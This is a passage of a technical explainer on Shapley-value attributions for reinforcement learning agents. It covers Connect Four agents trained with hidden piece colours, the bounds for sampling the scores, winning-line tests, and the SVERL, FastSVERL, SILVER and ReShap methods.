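| Win rate, 2,000 simulations | 0.825 | 0.91 | 0.497 | 0.328 |
| Optimal moves out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

Training with hidden features made the agents clearly weaker, especially against stronger opponents. Increasing the opponent's simulations from 500 to 2,000 lowered FI's win rate by 6 percentage points, PI-50's by 30 and PI-100's by 36. With 1,000 games, chance would rarely move a win rate by more than about 3 points. But the table covers only one agent of each kind, and another training run might give somewhat different results.

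PI-50 looks as good as FI by the count of optimal moves, but this count is weaker evidence than the win rates because all 41 positions come from a single game. Two perfect players may never reach the positions where PI-50 makes mistakes against tree search. PI-100 is by far the weakest on both measures. Wäldchen and colleagues could not beat PI-50 themselves, and they chose it for comparing explanation methods.

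One likely reason for the loss is that PI-100 and PI-50 rarely train on complete boards. With 20 pieces on the board, PI-100 gets the colour of every piece on only one turn in 20, and PI-50 on one in ten. Both also use the same network for many more kinds of input than FI does.

In self-play, the opponent also loses colours, so it sometimes cannot tell a threat from a harmless group of pieces. An agent may therefore learn to make threats that any competent player would block. An agent with this habit would do badly against tree search, which always works from the full board. Wäldchen and colleagues did not test how much each of these causes contributed.

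*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) suggests a remedy for the lack of practice. It also hides a uniformly drawn share of the input, from 0% to 100%, but only in half of the examples in every batch, and leaves the other half complete. On 16 text-classification datasets, the resulting models did as well on complete inputs as models trained without hiding, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Hiding parts of every example lowered performance and often made training unstable.

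A Connect Four agent could similarly play half of its training games with every colour visible to both sides, so that it sees complete boards and faces competent opponents. The mixture of games would no longer match the Shapley weights exactly, but the agent would still practise at every level of hidden features. The result for text may not carry over to self-play, where an agent's mistakes also affect its future training data.

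### How play declines as colours disappear

Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a trained agent could get used to an average amount of hidden colour and play worse when it sees more of the colours. They therefore hid different shares of the colours at random and measured the agents' play in three ways: how long they lasted against a perfect solver, how often they beat tree search with 1,000 simulations, and how often they beat a copy of themselves that saw every colour. In these games the agents drew their moves at random from the policy's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely move.

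None of the agents ever beat the solver, so game length is the useful measure of their play. A random player lasts 12 turns on average, and a second perfect solver lasts 41. FI lasted longest when every colour was visible, but its games shortened towards the random player's as colours disappeared, since it had never practised with any hidden. PI-50's games were slightly shorter with every colour visible, but it still outlasted the random player with every colour hidden, which its training had not included.

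Against the solver, PI-100 lasted the shortest time with full information, and slightly longer as more colours were hidden. This may be a mild case of the problem Wäldchen and colleagues were checking for. But PI-100 won less often with fewer colours against tree search and against its fully informed copy, as the other two agents did.

In results that Wäldchen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2022, PI-50 saw a random half of the colours and scored only 6.5% against a copy of itself that saw all of them, counting draws as half a win. The hidden colours therefore matter a great deal to its play, and a good choice of visible colours could do much better than a random one. The later tournament uses this to compare explanation methods.

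FI's decline shows why the training is necessary. Its network returns seven probabilities for a board with hidden colours without any sign of a problem. But FI may fall towards random play because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. PI-50 was trained on such boards, so a drop in its performance is much better evidence that the missing colours were useful.

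### Does this explain a different agent?

Training with hidden features produces a new agent, and an explanation of its moves may not apply to the original agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) raise this objection in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. A new policy trained on partial observations "solves a different optimisation problem", so it may not behave as the original agent would with the same features hidden. A difference in behaviour is especially likely if the original agent was not optimal or did not learn from rewards. The new training may also fail to settle on a policy when too much is hidden.

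Beechey and colleagues argue that using a placeholder for hidden features without changing the training is no better, because the agent has no reason to treat the placeholder as a sign that something is missing. FI's decline fits this argument. The researchers conclude that changing the training is unsuitable for explaining an existing agent but may be a promising direction for future work.

The Connect Four results support the objection for FI. FI and PI-50 have the same architecture, but FI wins 91% of its games against the strongest tree search, while PI-50 wins about half. The two agents must therefore choose different moves in many positions, and even where they choose the same move, they may rely on different pieces. This makes an explanation of PI-50 poor evidence about FI.

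But PI-50 does not have to stand in for FI, because in the Connect Four experiment it is both the agent that plays and the agent whose moves the researchers explain. Madsen and colleagues likewise require that the language model people use be the one researchers test. The remaining question is whether a developer would accept weaker play in exchange for an agent that can process partial inputs. Given the losses in the table, few who care about winning would. An agent of moderate strength is good enough, however, for comparing explanation methods, which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as the main use of their approach.

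Part of the objection remains even when the same agent is deployed and explained. PI-50's output on a partial board is the move it has learned to make under uncertainty, which can differ from the average of its moves on the possible complete boards. Suppose the hidden colours mean that either column 3 wins at once, with probability 0.6, or column 5 does, with probability 0.4. On the complete boards, a good agent always plays the winning column, so the conditional rule gives column 3 a value of 0.6. But an agent trained for reward does best by always playing column 3 on the partial board, so its value for column 3 is close to 1.

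If the odds were even, both columns would earn the same reward on average, and apart from the small entropy term, training would not determine how the agent divides its probability between them. Training on partial boards therefore does not guarantee that the agent's output on them is meaningful. This is a problem for attributions calculated from PI-100, because boards with few visible colours often have no clearly best move.

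Someone who needs to explain FI itself can keep the encoding and the hiding rule but train a surrogate instead of a new player. The surrogate would receive partial boards and learn, by minimizing squared error, to predict FI's move probabilities on the complete boards. In the example above, it would learn 0.6 for column 3 if FI plays the winning move each time. Beechey and colleagues define an agent's behaviour under missing information by this average, and prove that no other policy limited to the visible features has a smaller mean squared difference from the original. FI would keep its full playing strength, but the explanation would again depend on how accurately a second network predicts the first.

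## Computing and checking attributions from the trained agent

PI-50 and PI-100 give move probabilities for boards with hidden colours, so we can read a characteristic function directly from their outputs and compute Shapley values for a move without filling in any colours. When the agent is about to win, we can also compare the Shapley values with the pieces that make the win possible.

### Two characteristic functions

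Take a board $s$ with $t$ pieces, and let $s^{(S)}$ be the same board with only the colours in coalition $S$ visible. Let $a^*$ be the column that the agent considers most likely on the full board. Wäldchen and colleagues define

$$v_{\text{pol}}(S)=P(a^*\mid s^{(S)}),\qquad v_{\text{val}}(S)=V(s^{(S)}).$$

The first function is the probability that the agent gives, on the partial board, to column $a^*$, the move it would choose with full information. This column stays the same for every coalition, even when another column has a higher probability on the partial board. The second function is the value head's estimate of the reward, between −1 and 1.

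The two can score the same piece differently. Suppose the agent can win at once in column 3 but would almost certainly win later anyway. A piece in the winning line may then matter a lot for the choice of column 3 but hardly at all for the expected reward. Wäldchen and colleagues use $v_{\text{pol}}$ because the policy head chooses the moves, while the value head only helps with training.

The agent always sees where the pieces are, so the scores cover only what the colours add.

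### Sampling the orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the colours can appear. Permutation sampling estimates it from a random selection of orders:

1. Shuffle the pieces.
2. Hide every colour, run the agent and record $v$.
3. Reveal the colours one at a time in the shuffled order. Run the agent after each one, and credit the change in $v$ to the piece just revealed.
4. Repeat with new orders, then average the changes for each piece.

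This example uses three pieces, A, B and C, and invented numbers. Let $v$ be 0.2 when no colours are visible, 0.3 when only A's or only B's is visible, and 0.2 when only C's is visible. With two colours visible, $v$ is 0.8 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. With all three visible, $v$ is 0.9.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
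| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A and B matter mainly in combination, so whichever comes second gets most of the credit. Using only the first order would make B look five times as important as A.

Each row adds up to 0.7, the difference between $v$ with all the colours and $v$ with none. The sampled scores therefore have the right total even after a single order, so we can't use the total to check whether we have sampled enough.

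*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) points out that one walk through an order gives a contribution for every piece and takes $t+1$ runs of the model. The estimates are unbiased, and their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

### How many orders are enough?

Wäldchen and colleagues want each estimated score to be within 0.01 of the true one with 99% probability. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give the required number of orders as

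$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of exceeding it, and $r$ is the distance between the smallest and largest possible contributions. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$ and $r=1$, this comes to 26,492, which Wäldchen and colleagues give as about 26,500.

But $r$ should be 2. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so revealing a colour can change it by anything from −1 to 1. Since the formula squares $r$, four times as many orders are needed in the worst case, about 106,000. A proof in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) includes this factor of four. With 26,500 orders, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.02 with 99% probability. For $v_{\text{val}}$, contributions can range from −2 to 2, so meeting the original target would take about 424,000 orders.

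The guarantee also applies to only one piece at a time. To cover all 20 pieces on a board, we can add up their chances of error, as the same proof does. This replaces $2/\delta$ with $40/\delta$ and raises the requirement to about 166,000 orders.

These corrections probably barely change the actual scores, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for contributions that jump between the two extremes. If a piece's contributions had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error after 26,500 orders would be about 0.001.

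When a board has few pieces, we can calculate the Shapley values exactly by running the agent once on each coalition. A board with 20 pieces has 1,048,576 coalitions. On the same board, sampling 26,500 orders takes about 557,000 runs, and sampling the 106,000 orders needed to meet the worst-case bound takes about 2.2 million. Exact calculation takes fewer runs than meeting that bound on boards with up to 21 pieces. With 40 pieces there are over a trillion coalitions, so sampling is the only practical choice.

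Wäldchen and colleagues mention methods that get more accuracy from each run, but they think the extra computation isn't worthwhile for such a small input. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a newer method, Leverage SHAP, which samples the coalitions that matter most in a regression and achieves state-of-the-art accuracy.

All of these methods compute the scores from scratch for each new board. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to output the scores for any state, which saves work when there are many moves to explain or the agent is still learning.

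### Partial Shapley values

Computing full Shapley values requires testing the agent on boards with every possible number of hidden colours, and only PI-100 was trained on that whole range. PI-50 plays better, but it trained with at most about half the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define partial Shapley values for PI-50, which use only the orders of revealing colours in which enough are already visible before the piece's own colour is revealed.

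Let $q$ be the share of colours that must already be visible, and let $P_i^\pi$ be the set of pieces before piece $i$ in order $\pi$. The partial Shapley value is

$$\phi_i^{q}=\frac{1}{t!}\sum_{\pi:\,|P_i^\pi|\ge qt}\bigl[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\bigr].$$

Wäldchen and colleagues label these values by the share hidden, but their formula uses that number as the minimum share shown. The two readings match only at one half, the value they use for PI-50.

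On a board with 20 pieces and $q=0.5$, a piece's contribution counts only if at least ten others come before it, which happens in half of all orders. In the three-piece example, a contribution counts only if the piece comes last, so A gets $(0.6+0.6)/6=0.2$, B gets about 0.17 and C about 0.03. The ranking stays the same, but the total falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

Three of the four Shapley properties survive:

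- Symmetry holds because the same minimum applies to every piece.
- Linearity holds because the formula still only adds and subtracts values of $v$.
- The null-player property holds because a piece that never changes $v$ contributes zero in every order.

Partial scores violate efficiency because they leave out any information the agent gets from the first half of the colours. Suppose $v(S)$ is 1 when at least half the colours are visible and 0 otherwise. Partial scores count only contributions that start from a board where $v$ is already 1, so every piece scores zero, even though revealing all the colours raises $v$ from 0 to 1.

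Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that attributions need not satisfy efficiency, since multiplying every score by the same positive number breaks this property but leaves the ranking unchanged. They also object that Shapley values weight every coalition size equally, even though some sizes can be more informative than others. One of their examples uses the model $1.5x_1+x_2$ with two normally distributed features whose correlation is 0.6.

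At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-2$, that model's output is −0.5 and the conditional Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so $x_2$ ranks first. But the expected output given $x_1$ alone is 2.1, which is closer to the actual output than the −3.8 expected given $x_2$ alone. Kwon and Zou address this by learning the weight of each coalition size from data. Partial Shapley values are a simpler case, with zero weight for small coalitions and equal weight for the rest.

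### Searching for a small sufficient set

Another kind of explanation looks for a few pieces that are enough to produce the move. For a classifier that answers yes or no, a prime implicant explanation is the smallest coalition that guarantees the same answer as the full input. Wäldchen and colleagues adapt this to probabilities by fixing a maximum size $k$ and looking for

$$S^*=\arg\min_{|S|\le k}\bigl(v([t])-v(S)\bigr)^2,$$

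where $[t]$ is the set of all pieces. Checking every coalition can take too long. A board with 40 pieces has about 850 million sets of ten. They therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each piece with a weight between 0 and 1, and require the weights to add up to at most $k$. The weight multiplies the piece's entry in the red or blue grid.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, as Macdonald and colleagues describe it, then repeats two steps. It first uses the gradient to find up to $k$ pieces for which increasing the weight would reduce the mismatch fastest. It then moves all the weights part of the way towards a mask with 1 for those pieces and 0 for the others. A blend of two permitted masks is always permitted, so the weights stay within the limit. Wäldchen and colleagues run 50 rounds and use the final weights as scores.

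The fractional weights again produce inputs that are off the manifold. A red piece with weight 0.4 has the entries 0.4, 0 and 0 in the three grids, but the agent trained only on zeros and ones. Wäldchen and colleagues found that the agent almost always chose the right move on the fractional boards. When they showed it the $k$ highest-scoring pieces in full and hid the rest, it sometimes chose another column. The optimiser had found a mask that produced the right move but didn't correspond to a sufficient set of pieces.

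When $k$ is small, the fractions are unnecessary because every set of $k$ pieces can be tested. A board with all 42 fields occupied has only 11,480 sets of three pieces, far fewer than the number of runs used to sample one set of Shapley values. But showing only three colours on a crowded board would be off-manifold for PI-50, so this exact search suits only an agent like PI-100.

### Checking the scores against winning moves

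Most neural network decisions come with no correct explanation to compare an attribution against. A winning move in Connect Four is an exception, because it completes a line with three pieces already on the board. The partial-information agent finds an available winning move 99% of the time, so Wäldchen and colleagues argue that these three pieces can serve as the ground truth for its decision.

The test used 500 boards from games the agent played against itself. On each board, the agent was about to win and had at least 90% confidence in the winning move. The test counted how many of the three pieces with the highest attribution scores belonged to the winning line. If a move completed several lines at once, the pieces in any of them counted as correct.

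Partial Shapley values generally found at least two correct pieces on at least 75% of the boards. By comparison, three random pieces on a board with 20 would include at least two from a given line only about 5% of the time. The best results came from PI-50 with at least half the colours visible. Including boards with fewer visible colours, down to none, worsened the results for both PI-50 and PI-100.

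The Frank–Wolfe method was faster but less accurate. With a small $k$, it tended to find either all three pieces or none, and it often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. With a large $k$, many pieces reached the maximum weight of 1, and random tie-breaking made the ranking mediocre.

DeepSHAP, plain gradients, LRP and GuidedBackprop all found far more of the winning pieces than Shapley sampling did. GuidedBackprop passes a gradient backwards through the network but discards negative signals at each ReLU. All four methods have weaker theoretical support than Shapley values, and each can depend on off-manifold behaviour, as earlier sections explained. They still identify winning lines well for this agent and need far fewer runs of the network than Shapley sampling.

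A match with the winning line is weaker evidence that the attributions describe the agent's reasoning. The winning line makes the move correct under the rules, but the agent may have chosen the column for another reason, such as blocking the opponent. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the ground truth as the features that influence the model, whether or not it has learned the right relationships. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features built into synthetic data.

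A short program that searches the board for lines would get a perfect score on this test without running the agent, so the test cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from one that only matches the rules. A useful extra check would be to hide the colours of the three line pieces and see whether the probability of the winning move falls. Most boards have enough other pieces that the altered input would still be like those PI-50 was trained on.

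The test also suits methods that concentrate on the full board. A gradient depends only on how the network behaves near that board, where the agent is at least 90% sure of its move. Shapley sampling also uses the agent's output on boards with many colours hidden, where the agent plays much worse.

Wäldchen and colleagues hope future research will show that DeepSHAP approximates true Shapley values well for networks trained on real data. The winning-line test does not support this, because DeepSHAP finds so many more of the line's pieces than the sampled values do that the two must rank pieces differently on many boards.

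### Why fewer visible colours made the scores worse

The Shapley formula itself doesn't explain the poor results on nearly blank boards. If an agent played the winning column with probability 0.95 when it could see all three line colours, and 0.15 otherwise, every other piece would be a null player and score zero, while the three line pieces would share the credit equally. This holds for both full and partial Shapley values, so including boards with few visible colours would not make the attributions worse.

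However, Wäldchen and colleagues found that PI-100's policy was essentially random in many positions when more than half the colours were hidden. They suggest that the best move becomes ill-defined when the agent knows so little. In that case, training for reward leaves the policy largely undetermined, as in the earlier example of two equally good columns.

The entropy term in the training loss should favour an even split, but it is weak. The entropy of a choice among seven columns is at most $\ln 7\approx1.95$, and the loss multiplies it by 0.01. Spreading the probability evenly therefore lowers the loss by less than 0.02, while the rewards for winning and losing differ by 2.

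PI-100 is better evidence than PI-50. PI-50 never trained on nearly blank boards, so its results could get worse simply because those inputs are unfamiliar. PI-100 trained on them regularly, and its results still got worse. Evaluating a model on-manifold is therefore not enough if the training objective doesn't determine the model's output on the inputs being tested.

Purely random output would mostly cancel out because each score averages over many coalitions. On a board with 20 pieces, an error of 0.5 in the output when only one piece's colour is visible changes that piece's score by only 0.025. Arbitrary habits that persist across many boards would distort the scores more. For example, the agent might avoid the winning column whenever a certain corner piece is visible and red. That piece would then get a large negative score, although it has nothing to do with the win.

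### Giving the agent a well-defined target

Wäldchen and colleagues propose Q-learning as one remedy. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward for playing $a$ in state $s$ and then playing as well as possible. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An expected reward is well defined even when the agent knows almost nothing. If two columns are equally good, their estimates should be equal, whereas a policy could put all its probability on either one. With every colour hidden, the network should give a cautious estimate, such as a 50% chance of winning.

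We could then use $Q(s^{(S)},a^*)$ as the characteristic function. Wäldchen and colleagues accept that a Q-learning agent might play slightly worse than one trained with PPO. In their conference presentation, they also suggest training a value function. Their agents already have a value head, but the winning-line test used only the policy.

A surrogate model also has a well-defined target. Beechey and Şimşek train one to predict, from partial states, an agent's move probabilities given the full state. The surrogate learns an average of those probabilities, which exists even when nothing is visible and doesn't depend on which of several equally good moves a second agent happens to choose.

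For supervised learning, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that the training prefers to a wrong one. Two of them developed this idea with other researchers, as Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Their classifier, Arthur, sees only a few features of each input. One selector, Merlin, picks features that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, picks features that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which selector made the choice. Its loss for an input is

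$$(1-\gamma)\bigl[-\log A_{\text{correct}}\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[-\log(A_{\text{correct}}+A_{\text{don't know}})\bigr].$$

Here $A$ stands for Arthur's probabilities, the first bracket applies to Merlin's features and the second to Morgana's, and $\gamma$ is now a weight between 0 and 1. On Morgana's features, the loss penalizes "don't know" no more than the correct class, so Arthur can safely give that answer when the evidence is poor. But Arthur can also overuse it. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, Arthur tended to answer "don't know" for one of the two classes when it saw very few pixels.

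The design also made a bias harder to hide. In a test on census data, the researchers trained Arthur to accept only men, let it see one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's part of the loss, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, which still revealed their sex to Arthur. With it, Merlin showed sex directly despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance.

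## Explaining an agent's behaviour and results over a whole task

A Shapley value for a Connect Four move describes a single decision. Over a whole task, an agent makes many decisions, and each one affects what it sees next. If hiding a feature makes the agent turn left instead of right, it may reach different states and collect different rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) developed SVERL, a framework for this setting, which Beechey and colleagues extended in 2025.

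### The states an agent visits

For a supervised model, the conditional rule draws hidden features from the model's dataset. An agent produces its data by acting, so SVERL draws hidden features from the states that the agent's policy visits. Let $p^\pi(s)$ be the share of time an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, excluding states that end the task. Then $p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s'$, given that the features in coalition $S$ have the same values as in $s$.

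The distribution of states an agent visits can change what a feature reveals. In one of Beechey and colleagues' gridworlds, small mazes whose states are pairs of coordinates, the best policy is to go East in state 1 and North everywhere else. An agent with this policy never enters state 5, which has the same $x$ coordinate as state 1 but where the best action is North, so $x$ alone is enough to choose East in state 1. For an agent that did enter state 5, $x$ alone would not be enough, even if both agents acted identically in state 1.

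### What the agent does, obtains and predicts

SVERL has a separate characteristic function for each of three questions about a state $s$. For behaviour, it is the probability of an action $a$, averaged over the visited states that match the shown features:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)\,\pi(a\mid s').$$

The average can include actions that are impossible in $s$. Beechey and colleagues set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

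For outcomes, it is the return the agent actually obtains when it acts on partial information. The return $G$ is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted if the task calls for it:

$$v_{\text{out}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G\mid s_0=s\bigr].$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the averaged probabilities from $v_{\text{beh}}$ whenever the agent is in $s$, and the original policy $\pi$ everywhere else. The scores therefore show what the features of $s$ contribute through the decision made there.

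For predictions, it is the average of an estimate $\hat V$ of the return, which may come from the agent's value function or from an outside observer:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)\,\hat V(s').$$

Here the estimate is always for an agent that sees every feature, even when the person making the estimate sees only some of them. The agent's actions therefore don't change.

### A gridworld where the agent always goes North

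The difference matters because earlier researchers had applied SHAP to value functions to explain agents. Beechey and colleagues test this approach on a gridworld with four states. States 1 and 2 are in the lower row, where $y=1$, and states 3 and 4 are directly above them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal above the upper row adds 10. The best policy goes North in every state, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it spends a quarter of its time in each state.

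For state 1, the three characteristic functions and their Shapley values are:

| Question | Nothing shown | Only $x$ | Only $y$ | Both | $\phi_x$ | $\phi_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of North | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: return expected | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 |

An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts 8.5, the average over all four states. Learning that $y=1$ lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the observer knows $x$, so $y$ gets −0.5. This correctly answers the prediction question, since $y$ shows how far the agent is from the goal. But −0.5 is not the effect of $y$ on the agent's performance, because the agent goes North and earns 8 whatever it sees.

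The opposite can also happen. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so every prediction is 0 and no square gets any credit for the prediction. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, its two marks get the highest outcome scores, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them.

### When features change the decision but not the result

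In another example from Beechey and colleagues, a car reaches its destination by following two road signs. The first points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to equally short routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

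The car visits only these two junctions, so either feature is enough to tell them apart. Showing one feature therefore has the same effect as showing both, and each gets half of the difference that this makes:

| Junction | Question | Nothing shown | One or both shown | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 |
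| First | Return expected | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second | Return expected | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction determines which way the car turns but has no effect on the result. At the second junction, a car that guesses has an even chance of earning 9 or −1, so its average return is 4.

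The conditional rule gives distance half the credit even if the car only follows the arrows, which is the usual drawback of this rule. If we instead assume the car guesses whenever the arrow is hidden, direction gets 0.5 for behaviour at the first junction and distance gets zero.

Behaviour scores for one action can also mislead when there are several alternatives. In a third gridworld, $x$ raises the probability of the best action in one state more than $y$ does, but both have the same outcome score because $x$ also raises the probability of the worst action.

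### Hiding a feature once or throughout the task

The outcome function hides features only in the state being explained. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides them in every state to measure how much the agent depends on a feature throughout the task. Averaging its scores over the visited states gives one number per feature, which is 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$ in the gridworld where the agent goes East once.

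Both versions can take the agent to states it would not normally reach. These states are real, unlike a splice, but the agent may have had little practice in them. Outcome scores can then depend partly on how the agent handles unfamiliar states, even though the hidden features came from familiar ones.

Beechey and colleagues computed SVERL's scores exactly on a four-by-four version of Minesweeper with two mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, the square at (4, 2) had by far the highest outcome score. Many squares helped to locate the first mine, but only this one could locate the second. The 16 squares form 65,536 coalitions for each position, which is close to the limit for exact calculation.

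### Learning the scores instead of enumerating coalitions

With 36 features, there are about 69 billion coalitions for each state. FastSVERL, the method in Beechey and Şimşek's approximation paper, replaces the enumeration with two networks. One is a surrogate that learns the characteristic function for behaviour or prediction. The other learns to output the Shapley values $\hat\phi_i$ for any state by minimising

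$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over visited states and random coalitions. A coalition of size $k$ comes up with probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$, so very small and very large ones are the most common. With this weighting, the exact Shapley values give the smallest error among all scores that add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The network's scores may not quite add up, so FastSVERL divides the remaining difference equally among the features.

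Outcomes are harder to learn because each pair of state and coalition defines a different policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains one value network for all these policies, with the state being explained and the coalition as additional inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks against exact values in a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared errors for behaviour, outcomes and outcome Shapley values were all below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 is a typical miss of about 10 percentage points, so this bound alone does not guarantee accurate scores. Errors also accumulated, since networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

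Larger versions of the game had 24, 30 and 36 features, and the largest had at least 280 billion states. The characteristic network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Training therefore remained manageable at these sizes, but the scores could not be checked against exact values, which were infeasible to compute. A low loss for the Shapley network means only that it agrees with the characteristic network, which may be wrong.

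A shortcut removes the characteristic network and replaces $v(S)$ in the loss with the agent's action probability in one random visited state that matches the shown features. Individual targets are noisy, but their average is $v(S)$, so the best solution is unchanged. In small Mastermind, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. The shortcut requires a way to draw matching states, which is easy when there are only 53 states. In tasks with continuous measurements, exact matches would be as rare as they were in the abalone data.

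### Keeping up with a changing policy

While an agent is learning, every change to its policy changes the states it visits, so old explanations go out of date. Beechey and Şimşek therefore trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, using the same stored experience. They tried 1, 2, 10 and 50 explanation updates for each policy update. With 1 or 2, the error in the prediction scores jumped when the agent's returns rose sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low.

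Much of the stored experience comes from older policies. To correct for this, FastSVERL weights each stored step by the probability of its action under the current policy, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. In a separate test on behaviour, the weights reduced the error, but fresh data from the current policy worked better. This may be because the weights average 1 in each state if the older policy could take every action, so they cannot fully correct for differences in how often the two policies reach that state.

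### From attributions to readable rules

Shapley values explain one state at a time and do not tell a reader what the agent will do in the next one. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use them to build a simple rule that could replace the agent. Their method, known as SILVER, works as follows:

1. Compute the on-manifold Shapley values of each state visited in 100 runs.
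2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar scores are together.
3. Find states about halfway between two clusters, where the agent should be undecided.
4. Fit a linear boundary through those states.

For CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the rule for a PPO agent is to push left if

$$-0.193x-0.523\dot x-\theta-\dot\theta+0.0014>0,$$

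and right otherwise. Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their speeds. A pole falling to the right makes the left-hand side negative, so the cart moves right to catch it.

Li and colleagues extracted rules from agents trained with the algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. Over ten episodes of CartPole, all three rules reached the maximum score of 500. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the PPO and A2C rules beat the original agents and the DQN rule did slightly worse.

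The results show that simple rules can control these tasks, but not that Shapley values are needed to find them. If the two actions are coded 0 and 1, the efficiency property of Shapley values means that a state's scores add up to its action minus the average action. The clustering is therefore used to infer the agent's action in a state, which we could get directly by running the agent on that state.

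With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so its scores no longer show which action it belongs to. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses the agent's own choice of action, but only for the boundary states. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, nine actions give 36 pairs of clusters, and so 36 boundary points from which to learn a rule.

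*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points. It records every state and action in 1,000 episodes and fits a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to all of them. It uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter, not to fit the rules. On CartPole, its linear rules performed about as well as SILVER's.

The table gives each rule's return as a percentage of the original agent's. It leaves out A2C in the first two games, where the agent took the same action at every step.

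| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

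Linear regression fails because it predicts an action's number as if it were a quantity. Road Runner has 18 actions, and action 8 is not the right choice for a state that falls between actions 4 and 12. Beechey and colleagues had warned against averaging discrete actions for the same reason, yet ReShap's characteristic function for deterministic policies averages them. ReShap's algorithm also computes the attributions with SHAP, which usually ignores dependence between features, so the scores may not be on-manifold in practice.

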